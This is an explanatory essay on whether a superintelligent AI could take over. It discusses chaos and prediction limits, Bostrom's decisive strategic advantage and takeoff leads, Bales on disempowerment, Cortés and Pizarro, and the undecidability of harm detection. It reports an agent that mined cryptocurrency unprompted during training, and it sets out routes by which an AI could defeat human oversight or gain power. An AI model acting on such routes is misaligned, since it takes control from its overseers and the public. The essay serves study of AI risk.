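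This idea comes from the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to go through every step. The motion of one planet around a star is reducible, because a formula gives its position in a thousand years with hardly more work than its position tomorrow. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram writes that AI cannot get around irreducibility, but that every irreducible process also has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects that someone can work out with limited effort. Science mostly concentrates on these pockets.

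In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found such pockets in cellular automata, which are simple systems made of rows of cells that change from step to step according to the states of their neighbours. One of these automata can carry out any computation that a computer can, so in general there is no shortcut to predicting what it will do. Yet its behaviour became predictable when they described the row in less detail. *Prediction* (2010) discusses a more familiar case, the air in an office. The room contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but anyone can predict that the air will not all gather in one corner.

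Ball specifies that the superintelligence must say exactly where the water will be, but people rarely need such exact answers. Someone choosing a site for a town wants to know which valleys will flood, and a good geologist could probably say a lot about that from the map. A reader who commented on Ball's essay made a similar point about takeovers, arguing that predicting every lake and river is far harder than doing all the work in an economy. Humans already do all that work, though they cannot make such predictions.

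An irreducible process can also be simulated faster than it happens in nature, as long as the simulation computes every step. Weather services simulate next week's atmosphere in a few hours. A simulation of the dry planet would probably still go wrong, because small errors in the map would grow until the simulated rivers no longer matched the real ones.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Systems in which small errors grow exponentially are called chaotic. Chaos is a different limit from irreducibility because it can prevent prediction even when the calculation is easy. Wolfram also distinguishes the two in *Intrinsic limits in science*, and suspects that the supposed limit from chaos comes from an incomplete analysis of the systems. Heninger and Johnson, who wrote that superintelligence is not omniscience, think chaos does set a real limit. AI Impacts, the research group that published their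 work, calculated how low this limit is in a simplified game of pinball.

Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. The player launches a ball between them and tries to keep it bouncing from disk to disk for as long as possible. Each disk has radius R, and the gap between any two disks is at least L.

Now compare two launches that are identical except that the second ball travels along a path a tiny distance d to one side of the first. Since the disk is curved, the balls hit it at points separated by a small angle, which is d / (R cos θ), where θ is the angle at which the first ball strikes. A bounce doubles this angle, so the paths spread apart as the balls travel to the next disk. By the time they have covered the distance L, the gap between them is at least

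2L × d / (R cos θ), which is never less than (2L / R) × d,

because cos θ is never more than 1. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, 2L / R is 5, so the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After N bounces, it is at least 5ᴺ times as large as it was at the start.

Suppose the player can place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that the player expected to hit the centre of a disk might miss the disk entirely. Dividing 2 cm by 5 for each bounce gives the precision the player needs at launch to predict the ball's position to within 2 cm after that many bounces.

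| Bounces ahead | Precision needed at launch | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 micrometres | Thinner than most human hairs |
| 8 | 51 nanometres | Half the width of a flu virus |
| 11 | 0.4 nanometres | Four atoms |
| 12 | 0.08 nanometres | Less than one atom |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres | An eighth of the width of a proton |

Predicting each further bounce requires five times the precision. A player who can measure to a micrometre can predict six bounces, and a rival whose instruments are 10,000 times more precise can predict eleven. Instruments better than that don't help, because in quantum mechanics measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, which spoils the prediction after a similar number of bounces.

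The weather is chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson say that forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than guesses based on past records for the same place. Those records remain useful because the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In some systems, however, the statistics also change chaotically, so they can't be predicted either.

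These results refute literal omnipotence. Some exact launch would produce a game of a hundred bounces, but no player who obeys the laws of physics could bring it about by aiming well. Genewein and colleagues list other limits that lead to the same conclusion, including the speed of light, the energy that computation requires, and the time it takes to build things. They write that superintelligence is "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier described superintelligence as "something approaching absolute power". Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines the limit from chaos with one from logic, which is that no consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can prove every truth.

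Humans face all of these limits too, so none of them rules out omnipotence relative to humans. To show that an AI would be weaker than people in some respect, Ball needs a limit that affects the AI more than it affects them. His examples of rivers and pinball do not provide one, but his points about money, secret knowledge and human oversight might, since people already have these things and an AI would have to acquire them or get around them.

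Some limits may also be less firm than they look. Genewein and colleagues include among the limits on intelligence the theory of which problems take computers too long to solve, but much of that theory rests on unproved conjectures. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted one of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a certain logic problem takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. The proof was machine-checked, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

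### Steering without long predictions

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even if nobody can predict the ball for more than a dozen bounces. AI Impacts explains that professional players avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They need to predict only one shot at a time.

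The task would be even easier for a player who could touch the ball in flight. If the player measured the ball's path to within a micrometre after each bounce and nudged it back on course, the error would grow to only about five micrometres before the next correction. The ball could then keep bouncing for as long as the player kept correcting it. Without the nudges, the same player would lose track of the ball after six bounces. The nudges can be very small because chaos magnifies them as it does errors. For this reason, one reader suggested in the comments on Heninger and Johnson's article that chaotic systems be called "steerable".

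In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead to a particular result. Excellent predictors with the same evidence will tend to agree, because there is only one world to predict, but excellent steerers may aim at opposite results, like generals on two sides of a war. Ball's definition concerns finding patterns in data, so it covers only prediction. A strict limit on long-range prediction is therefore weaker evidence about what an AI could achieve than he suggests. On the dry planet, a superintelligence might have no idea where a river would run in fifty years and still be able to determine its course by digging a channel.

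They agree with Ball about the need for experiments and do not claim that thinking can replace them. They write that to predict the physical world well, a mind often has to design an apparatus, build it and observe the results, and that it may discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets.

Steering a chaotic system requires continued intervention, unlike making a single correct prediction. Another reader of Heninger and Johnson pointed out that such a system stops doing what its controller wants once the controller loses contact with it. The controller may also have rivals, and a faster rival can cancel out the interference of a more intelligent one. For example, a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees even if a genius opens the window once a day. An AI that had to manage an unpredictable world would need to keep watching and intervening, and every intervention would give people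 a chance to notice it. This is probably the best version of Ball's point about complex systems. Its strength depends on who reacts faster, and software usually reacts faster than people do, except where someone has to be physically present.

Heninger and Johnson apply the same reasoning to human minds. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control anyone precisely over the long term. A reader replied that people manipulate one another all the time without predicting exactly what the other person will do. A swindler who writes to a million people does not need to know which of them will answer, though someone who has to persuade a particular guard on a particular night would benefit from a good prediction. An AI could avoid the problem by finding a plan that works whatever people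 do.

### Replies to the four obstacles

alont answers each of Ball's obstacles in turn. On complex systems, the answer is that an AI only has to handle them better than people do, not perfectly, and that a superintelligence could do this "by definition". The standard is reasonable, since people reshape the world without being able to predict it. But the appeal to a definition repeats the mistake of assuming that whoever is more intelligent must come out ahead. A system might be better than people at economics and biology in general and still be worse at managing a particular power station than the engineers who have run it for twenty years.

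On capital, alont cites AI systems that have already acquired resources. In March 2026, an experimental agent called ROME started mining cryptocurrency during its training, although nobody had told it to. Another, Truth Terminal, came to hold more than a million dollars in cryptocurrency by promoting a token on social media. These cases show that an AI can get money, but the amounts are tiny compared with the well over ten billion dollars that an advanced chip factory costs. An AI might not need to own a factory, though. How much capital it needs depends on the plan, and Ball does not say which plan he has in mind.

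Hidden knowledge looks like a more serious obstacle, because people have something the AI lacks. alont replies that people regularly steal secrets by breaking into computers or by deceiving or bribing insiders. At least eight spies passed information from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and in 2025 nine TSMC engineers were caught after taking more than a thousand photographs of confidential diagrams. But a photograph records only what somebody has drawn or written down, and Ball also meant knowledge that nobody can write down. Even with its spies, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States.

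An AI with money, or with a company acting for it, could get around this obstacle more simply by buying chips, as Apple buys TSMC's chips without knowing how to make them. Hayek himself concluded that prices let people benefit from knowledge they do not have. An AI that bought its chips would depend on TSMC's staff continuing to come to work, so it could not kill them or let their industry collapse without losing its supply. The reader who commented on Ball's essay accepts this, and thinks takeover is unlikely as long as AI systems cannot do every job in the economy, including building the machines that print chips, because they could not look after themselves afterwards. Tacit knowledge may therefore protect people until AI systems acquire it through practice, which some may get by working inside the firms.

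Ball's last obstacle is human oversight. alont objects that oversight would work only if the people doing the checking knew what they were dealing with, could not be deceived and cooperated with one another. alont compares relying on it to expecting a prison to hold someone more intelligent than all its guards and designers combined. But prisons hold many people who are more intelligent than their guards, because a wall works on everyone and a guard who counts the prisoners every evening does not have to outwit them. Oversight that depends on someone's judgement of what an AI tells them is much easier to defeat than a rule that two people must be in the room before a machine will start. Ball does not say which kind of oversight he is relying on.

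Human conquerors face the same four obstacles. Every would-be dictator has needed money, faced unpredictable events, lacked information that others were hiding and had officials trying to stop them. Most failed, but some succeeded without being close to omniscient. If the mere existence of these obstacles made AI takeover nearly impossible, it would make dictatorship nearly impossible too. Ball could reply that taking over the whole world is much harder than taking over a country, which is true, but his argument would then depend on the size of the obstacles rather than on the fact that intelligence has limits.

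The forum reply arguing that omnipotence was never the requirement describes a future in which AI systems do most jobs, control a billion robots and run laboratories, media companies and armed forces. These systems would not have to overcome most of Ball's obstacles, because people would already have given them the money, the access and much of the responsibility for oversight. Ball himself imagines a similar future, in which a version of Anthropic's model Claude is so deeply embedded in American infrastructure and large organisations that it is hard to picture life without it. He raises this as a problem for aligning the next version, and says nobody knows how much harder alignment would become. But it is also a problem for his argument about takeover, since at least two of his four obstacles, capital and human oversight, would be much smaller in such a world.

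### How hard the steps are

Ball and his critics agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. None of them thinks a superintelligence could do anything at all, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. They disagree about whether an AI could take over within such limits. Knowing the limits does not settle this. Genewein and colleagues say the limits they list do not easily show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. They also set a high standard for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. A system could meet this standard and still take a long time to finish some projects.

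*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI systems might become, but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It suggests choosing one technology and defining it precisely, then stating assumptions about the AI systems, such as how many there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and estimating how long those systems would take to develop it.

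One objection is that people cannot know what a superintelligence would think of. Epoch AI answers that they can first estimate what a less capable system could do. If a billion AI systems, each as good as the best human experts, could develop molecular manufacturing within a few years, then a billion more intelligent ones could too, and nobody would need to know how they think to conclude this. If the expert-level systems could not do it, a superintelligence might still succeed, but the estimate would show what extra abilities it would need.

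Such estimates have worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked its successful examples to make its point. It knows of only one public estimate of the kind it wants, by Damon Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that its energy production could double within weeks.

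That is much faster than any economy has grown, but it assumes that the robots already exist. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the step that Ball and Yudkowsky argue about, from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to machines that could threaten everyone. Such an estimate would matter for policy, because Ball says he would support a ban if he believed an AI could take that step overnight.

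## How much power an AI takeover would need

Whether an AI could take over depends on the strength of its opponents as well as on the difficulty of the engineering. A few hundred machine guns would have won any battle of the Middle Ages, but they would make little difference in a modern war. Bostrom thinks a "decisive strategic advantage" would make world domination possible, but how much power that advantage requires depends on what everyone else can do.

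### World domination as a relative power

*Superintelligence 8* gives Bostrom's list of six abilities that might matter most to an AI trying to take control: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. He calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI could be the best hacker in the world without having the hacking superpower, because all the world's security engineers together, with their own AI tools, might still outdo it. It could also gain the superpower without improving, if enough of those engineers lost their jobs.

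Bostrom also thinks that an agent with no opponents would need surprisingly little ability to eventually take over much of the reachable universe, if it were patient, free of internal conflict, and careful about risks that could end civilisation. He thinks human intelligence would already be enough. If he is right, an AI would need most of its power to overcome opposition.

A successful takeover might produce a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. Bostrom also includes a moral code that enforces itself because its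 followers favour each other, as long as it produces coordinated action across the whole world.

An AI powerful enough to take over might still fall short of omnipotence relative to humans. It might hold power securely for centuries by controlling weapons and communications, yet be poor at medicine. If doctors refused to work for it, it could not cure diseases that humanity could have cured without it.

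A takeover would also be easier than matching everything humanity could do by acting together. Bostrom says that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, which humanity cannot do at present. An AI would face about two hundred governments and many companies, most of which distrust one another. It would have to beat only the opposition that people managed to organise.

### The lead and the length of the takeoff

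Bostrom's main reason for thinking that one project could get far enough ahead is the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, and a slow one lasts decades. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) summarises his argument as saying that a project gets a decisive strategic advantage if its capability is far enough ahead of other projects', and that a faster takeoff widens the gap.

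Bostrom looked at Cold War strategic technologies to estimate how long a typical lead might be. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. The United States launched its first satellite about four months after the Soviet Union did, and sent its first astronaut into space about one month after Yuri Gagarin's flight.

A simple model, which is not Bostrom's own, gives an idea of what such leads would be worth. Suppose that a takeoff makes an AI a thousand times more capable, at a steady exponential rate, over T months. The leader starts L months before its closest rival, and both grow equally fast. When the leader finishes, it is

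1000^(L/T)

times as capable as the rival, or a full thousand times as capable if the rival has not started yet.

| Leader's lead | Takeoff of one week | Takeoff of one year | Takeoff of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,000 times | 1.8 times | 1.03 times |
| 4 months | 1,000 times | 10 times | 1.1 times |
| 49 months | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 4.1 times |

In a fast takeoff, a one-month lead is as useful as a four-year lead, whereas in a slow takeoff even a four-year lead makes the leader only about four times as capable as its rival.

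Growth might also accelerate during the takeoff, which would widen the gap. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to an AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader is six months ahead, so when it finishes, its rival is still three months away from explosive progress. If, for illustration, capability doubled in the first nine months and then increased 500-fold in the last three, the leader would finish about 630 times as capable as its rival, compared with about 32 times if growth had been steady. Bostrom thinks a leader in this position could disable the competing projects and make its control permanent.

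*The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI or several would end up in control, treats this comparison between the first system's speed and the second system's delay as a natural starting point that needs refining. One complication is that the lead may change. Competitors can steal or copy the leader's work, and if they have good AI systems too, they may need only weeks to repeat what took the leader months. OpenAI counts the ways an advantage spreads as one of the features of AI most likely to affect international security. Bostrom accepts that imitation usually helps those behind, but he thinks a project that falls too far behind may no longer understand what it is copying. A leader might also prevent leaks or sabotage its rivals.

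Others have tried to show that a slower takeoff would be enough. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued this for a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. Within a few months he found an important flaw in one of his main arguments, and he presented an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

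### Coalitions and deterrents

In a reply to Bostrom included in *Superintelligence 7*, AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that new technologies rarely let small groups dominate. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. It can also usually gain more by selling the technology than by keeping it. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, and that even then it would account for only a modest share of the world's output. If it became only a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

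The estimate depends on where the project starts. A project that already spends a hundred billion dollars a year would need a hundredfold increase, rather than the 10,000-fold increase needed by one that spends a billion, and the largest AI companies now spend far more than a billion. A reader objected that a project could dominate the economy without outproducing it, since controlling the main armies might be enough. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, so a company that dominated the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's.

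Rivals can also combine. In the model above, a leader with a four-month lead in a one-year takeoff ends up ten times as capable as its closest rival. If capabilities added up, eleven rivals as capable as the closest one would together be ahead of the leader. But they would have to trust one another enough to share what they had, and the leader would have a strong reason to offer some of them a better deal.

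A country with nuclear weapons could prevent world domination even if it were far weaker than the leader, as long as it could retaliate. In a podcast discussion summarised by Rodriguez, two guests argue that AI might make a disarming first strike more effective, but that near certainty of success would remain extremely hard to achieve because nobody can test such a strike on the real target. Destroying 95% of a 300-warhead arsenal would leave 15 warheads, which could still destroy 15 cities. The guests think a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation.

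Deterrence assumes that the attacker has something to lose. An AI might not care about cities, but it would probably care about the data centres and power stations that keep it running. People could threaten those only if they knew where the important ones were and the AI had no replacements.

### Having an advantage without using it

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated launching or threatening a first strike. A reader of *Superintelligence 7* doubts that this would have worked, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany a few years earlier. Katja Grace adds that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group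 inside it would have struggled to do so.

The United States did not try to take over the world when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bostrom lists several things that hold people back from seizing power and argues that an AI might lack them. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might value its second million computers as much as its first. Human conspirators also have reason to fear each other. If 60 people out of 100 can take power and exclude the rest, then 35 of those 60 can exclude the other 25. A single AI with unified aims would not have this problem.

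### Gaining power without taking it from others

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power over someone, which is the ability to make them act as they otherwise would not, from power to do things, which is the capacity for a broad range of actions. He thinks people confuse the two when they assume, as they often do, that humans must lose power if AI systems gain it.

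Power over others need not be bad for them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. But when such power is illegitimate, which Bales calls domination, the people subject to it have lost some power of their own. One side's gain then always involves the other side's loss, as in Wang's theorem about full control.

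Power to do things, by contrast, can grow without anyone losing any. A scientist who discovers a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients. Humans can also lose this power without anyone gaining it, as they did in the version of the irrigation example where the choices had to match.

The usual argument that AI systems would seek power concerns the power to do things. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, energy and technology, so systems with very different goals might all try to acquire them, but this does not mean that humans would end up with less.

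Bales sees two ways to fill the gap in the argument. An AI might want control over people as a means to its goals, or it might reduce what people can do by acquiring and using resources. If two parties want the same land, only one can have it. Someone who drains a marsh or poisons a river also changes what everyone nearby can do, even without giving them orders.

### What each loss would require

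Bales separates domination from two other losses. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People in a comfortable, well-run zoo could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated.

| Loss | What AI systems would have to be able to do | What might make them willing |
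|---|---|---|
| Domination | Control what people do, through force, money or manipulation | They benefit from human labour or fear human interference |
| Incapacitation | Take or ruin most of what people need to live well | Their goals are so large that they want nearly everything |
| Disenfranchisement | Control most resources or make the decisions that shape civilisation | Their goals extend far into the future and require vast resources |

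If AI systems ran the army and the economy and could ignore human interests, they could probably take control of people at any time. Some philosophers call this ability domination, even if the systems never use it. Bales accepts that AI systems with as much power as he assumes for the sake of argument would probably dominate people in this sense, but he concentrates on whether they would exercise control.

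For AI systems to take control of people, their abilities might have to fall within a certain range. A weak system could not control people. A very strong one would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human resistance, so it might not try to control them. Bales calls this range a Goldilocks zone. AI systems might pass through it as they improve. But the zone might not exist, because any system strong enough to control people might also be strong enough not to need them.

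Force would also have to work better than trade. A system that attacked people would provoke them to try to shut it down, using whatever other AI systems they still controlled. Paying people might get the same work done at less risk, and people who depend on trade with the system would have a reason to leave it alone. But a system that gained power through trade might still use that power to control people, as critics accuse some international lenders of doing.

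Incapacitation does not require a Goldilocks zone, because an AI might want humans' farmland for solar panels even if humans were neither useful nor threatening to it. Whether it would take enough land to ruin their lives depends mainly on the scope of its goals. An AI that has to advise on one share trade within the next minute needs few resources, while one that has to make as much money as possible, for as long as possible, can always use more. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have goals of the second kind. He also notes that very many systems with small goals might together have the same effect, as locusts do, but he does not pursue this possibility.

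People can be disenfranchised even if they keep the means to live well. Bales imagines that humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The AI systems might leave Earth alone because they care a little about humans, or because human weapons could do them too much damage if they attacked. Humans would govern themselves but have no say over almost everything else. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he finds it hard to separate what the word means from how bad the situation would be.

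If humans kept Earth only because of their weapons, the AI systems would not be omnipotent relative to them, because humans could still guarantee some outcomes there whatever the systems did. So humanity could lose nearly all of its influence over the long-term future even if AI systems were not omnipotent relative to humans.

Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely strong AI power, and that the case for expecting such power is speculative. He lists ten claims that matter to the argument. Four are about goals: that some AI systems will have them, that some of these goals will be very large in scope, that humans will not control the goals well enough, and that the goals will lead the systems to seek power. Three are about strength: that the systems will be much more capable than humans, that they will outnumber humans, and that humans will voluntarily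 give them a great deal of power. The last three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than cooperation, and that AI systems will gain power in ways that take it from others.

Radical disempowerment could happen even if some of these claims are false, so multiplying their probabilities together does not give its probability. It would also not be certain even if all of them were true. Bales says that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's conclusions are fairly well supported given their assumptions, but that those assumptions need better evidence. The claim that people will hand over power voluntarily may need the least further evidence, because organisations come to depend on AI so easily.

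### Cortés and Pizarro

Writers who warn about AI takeover often point out that small groups have conquered large societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec Empire fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, one reader offered these conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage. Others answered that the Spaniards had help from disease and local allies.

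The war in Mexico gives some idea of how much each factor contributed. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. He already had steel, horses and guns, and he had just taken over a larger Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. A few months later smallpox reached the city and killed many of its people, including the new emperor. Cortés returned in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. He had also built ships to control the lake around the city. The city fell after a siege of about three months.

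Better weapons alone were therefore not enough. The effects of the allies and the epidemic are harder to separate, since both helped the Spaniards in 1521 and the epidemic killed Tlaxcalans too. Historians now generally consider local allies central to the conquest, but still disagree about how much the other factors mattered. Without their weapons, though, the Spaniards might not have lived long enough to gather so many allies.

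Superior arms explain more of Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa than of the conquest that followed. Pizarro's men ambushed Atahualpa, whose attendants were mostly unarmed, and killed thousands without losing a single Spaniard. But Atahualpa had only just won a civil war against his half-brother, which began after the previous emperor died, probably in an epidemic. Many on the defeated side welcomed the Spaniards, and other peoples joined them against the Incas. When the Incas rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cusco for months, fewer than 200 Spaniards held the city with the help of local fighters. The last independent Inca state survived until 1572.

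Neither Cortés in Mexico nor Pizarro in Peru could have defeated the whole population acting together, but each had enough power to tip the balance between groups that were already enemies. Kokotajlo argued that an AI would also have human help. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and be in charge by the end, without any battle between humans and robots. The Tlaxcalans similarly thought they were using Cortés against the Aztecs, which was true at first.

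Cases like Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire are weaker evidence about superior intelligence, because Pizarro need not have been cleverer than Atahualpa to win. He had better weapons, and he knew how Cortés had seized an emperor in Mexico, while Atahualpa had no similar account of the Spaniards.

### Knowledge that people share

Katja Grace, who summarised Bostrom's argument in 2014, later objected in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that individual intelligence is not what made humans powerful. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this to discoveries that millions of people made and passed on, and to institutions that let strangers work together.

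An AI somewhat more intelligent than a person should not be able to do what a whole society can. About a hundred thousand people worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and it took several years even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician. Grace thinks that someone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself is mistaken by a factor of about a hundred thousand. That factor is probably too large, because most of the project's workers were building or operating its plants, although an AI would need plants as well.

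Grace allows for exceptions in fields where progress depends on a few very capable people, though weapons and factories depend on far more. If no mathematician can solve a problem, an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician may be the first to solve it, and so outdo all of humanity on that problem. The November 2026 AI proof of a conjecture about quantum computers may be an example.

She also argues that most of a modern person's power comes from their place in society. People can own property, earn wages, vote and hold office. If AI systems cannot do these things, their work will mostly enrich their owners and add to shared knowledge. A system twice as intelligent as any human would have the same technology as everyone else, and it would get a larger share only if people paid it.

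The natural reply is that an AI could be a society rather than an individual, like the 10,000 copies in alont's thought experiment. Grace largely concedes this. She thinks AI systems will probably be better than humans at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, which would put them in at least as strong a position as the usual argument supposes. In her view, whether they could take over depends on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it serves their own aims. Systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could, but probably not systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann.

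Her objection therefore counts mainly against a sudden takeover by one moderately superhuman system. It doesn't settle how many copies a takeover would need, or whether they would all pursue the same goal. Copies with different goals would be more like competing companies than one powerful society.

### Many AI systems instead of one

Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, predicts that AI will not produce a singleton and that the economy will remain pluralistic, competitive and fairly similar to the present one. Readers who agree with him add that if an AI tried to make money, others with similar tools would already have taken the easy opportunities, and AI systems that people direct would resist it. Another contributor doubts that an AI could simply persuade people to help it, because people are most open to those they trust and meet face to face, and an AI starts without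 such relationships.

Katja Grace argues that all the copies of an AI might together be far more productive than humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different people would own them and direct them towards different ends. This is what usually happens with new technology. Computers do far more arithmetic than people, for example, but people use them for many different purposes.

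One reader answers that another AI could still take over even if many AI systems were under control. It might run millions of copies of itself that divided up the work and pursued one goal day and night. The danger would depend on how many computers it could get and how well the others defended themselves, so the size of its lead matters here too. Copies of the same system in different companies might also cooperate better than their owners do. Bostrom makes a similar argument about a single large project. He says human organisations lose efficiency as they grow because employees have their own aims and some sell secrets, whereas the parts of an AI might be perfectly loyal.

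Even if Lee is right that no singleton will form, humans could lose much of their power. In the late nineteenth century, competing European states divided most of Africa among themselves. No single empire ruled the continent, but by 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent. Rival AI systems could likewise leave humans with little influence, especially if the systems found it easier to make agreements with each other than with people.

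Rivalry between the stronger powers did help some of those they threatened. Ethiopia bought modern weapons from several European countries, including Italy, and used them to defeat an Italian invasion in 1896. Humans might similarly ally with some AI systems against others, as Bales suggests, but they would need something to offer in return.

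## The proof that no program can detect every harmful program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can correctly judge whether every possible program is harmful. Many popular accounts presented this as a proof that nobody could control a superintelligence, but the theorem applies just as much to payroll software. Arguments about takeover therefore still rest on estimates, such as how long one project's lead will last or how many of its rivals will combine.

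### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. Whether it will is easy to judge for a program that prints a greeting and stops, or for one that counts upwards forever, but harder for others. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so if this is true, the search never ends. The conjecture was still open in November 2026, so nobody could say whether the program halts.

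The halting problem is to write a single program that determines whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input, and that always finishes with the right answer. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such program exists.

Suppose a program called Halt could determine whether any program would eventually stop on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which takes a program's code and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. Contrary loops forever if Halt outputs yes and stops if Halt outputs no. When Contrary runs on its own code, it therefore loops if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will loop. Halt is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

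No single method can determine whether every program halts, but people can work it out for many particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 tiny machines, each with five internal states, that were thought to run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none of them halts.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could decide, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm humans. They show that such a harm detector would also solve the halting problem.

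1. Take any program T and any input I. Run T in isolation, so that it cannot harm anyone while it runs.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
4. Apply the harm detector to HaltHarm. Its answer is yes exactly when T halts, so it solves the halting problem, which is impossible.

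In Pérez-Acle's version, a program searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a safe if it finds one. A gatekeeper with orders to keep the safe closed would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program as harmless.

Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result in 1953. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Alignment is such a property if anyone can define it exactly. Later papers that restate Rice's theorem as a result about alignment include *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). Alfonseca and colleagues point out that superintelligence is another such property, so no algorithm could reliably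 determine whether a program is superintelligent.

The proof does not depend on the machine being intelligent. HaltHarm is two lines long, and the same argument shows that nobody can write a perfect detector of harmful phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this. They note that people run billions of programs without proof that opening an app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet are confident for all practical purposes that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot answer that question.

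### What a checker can still do

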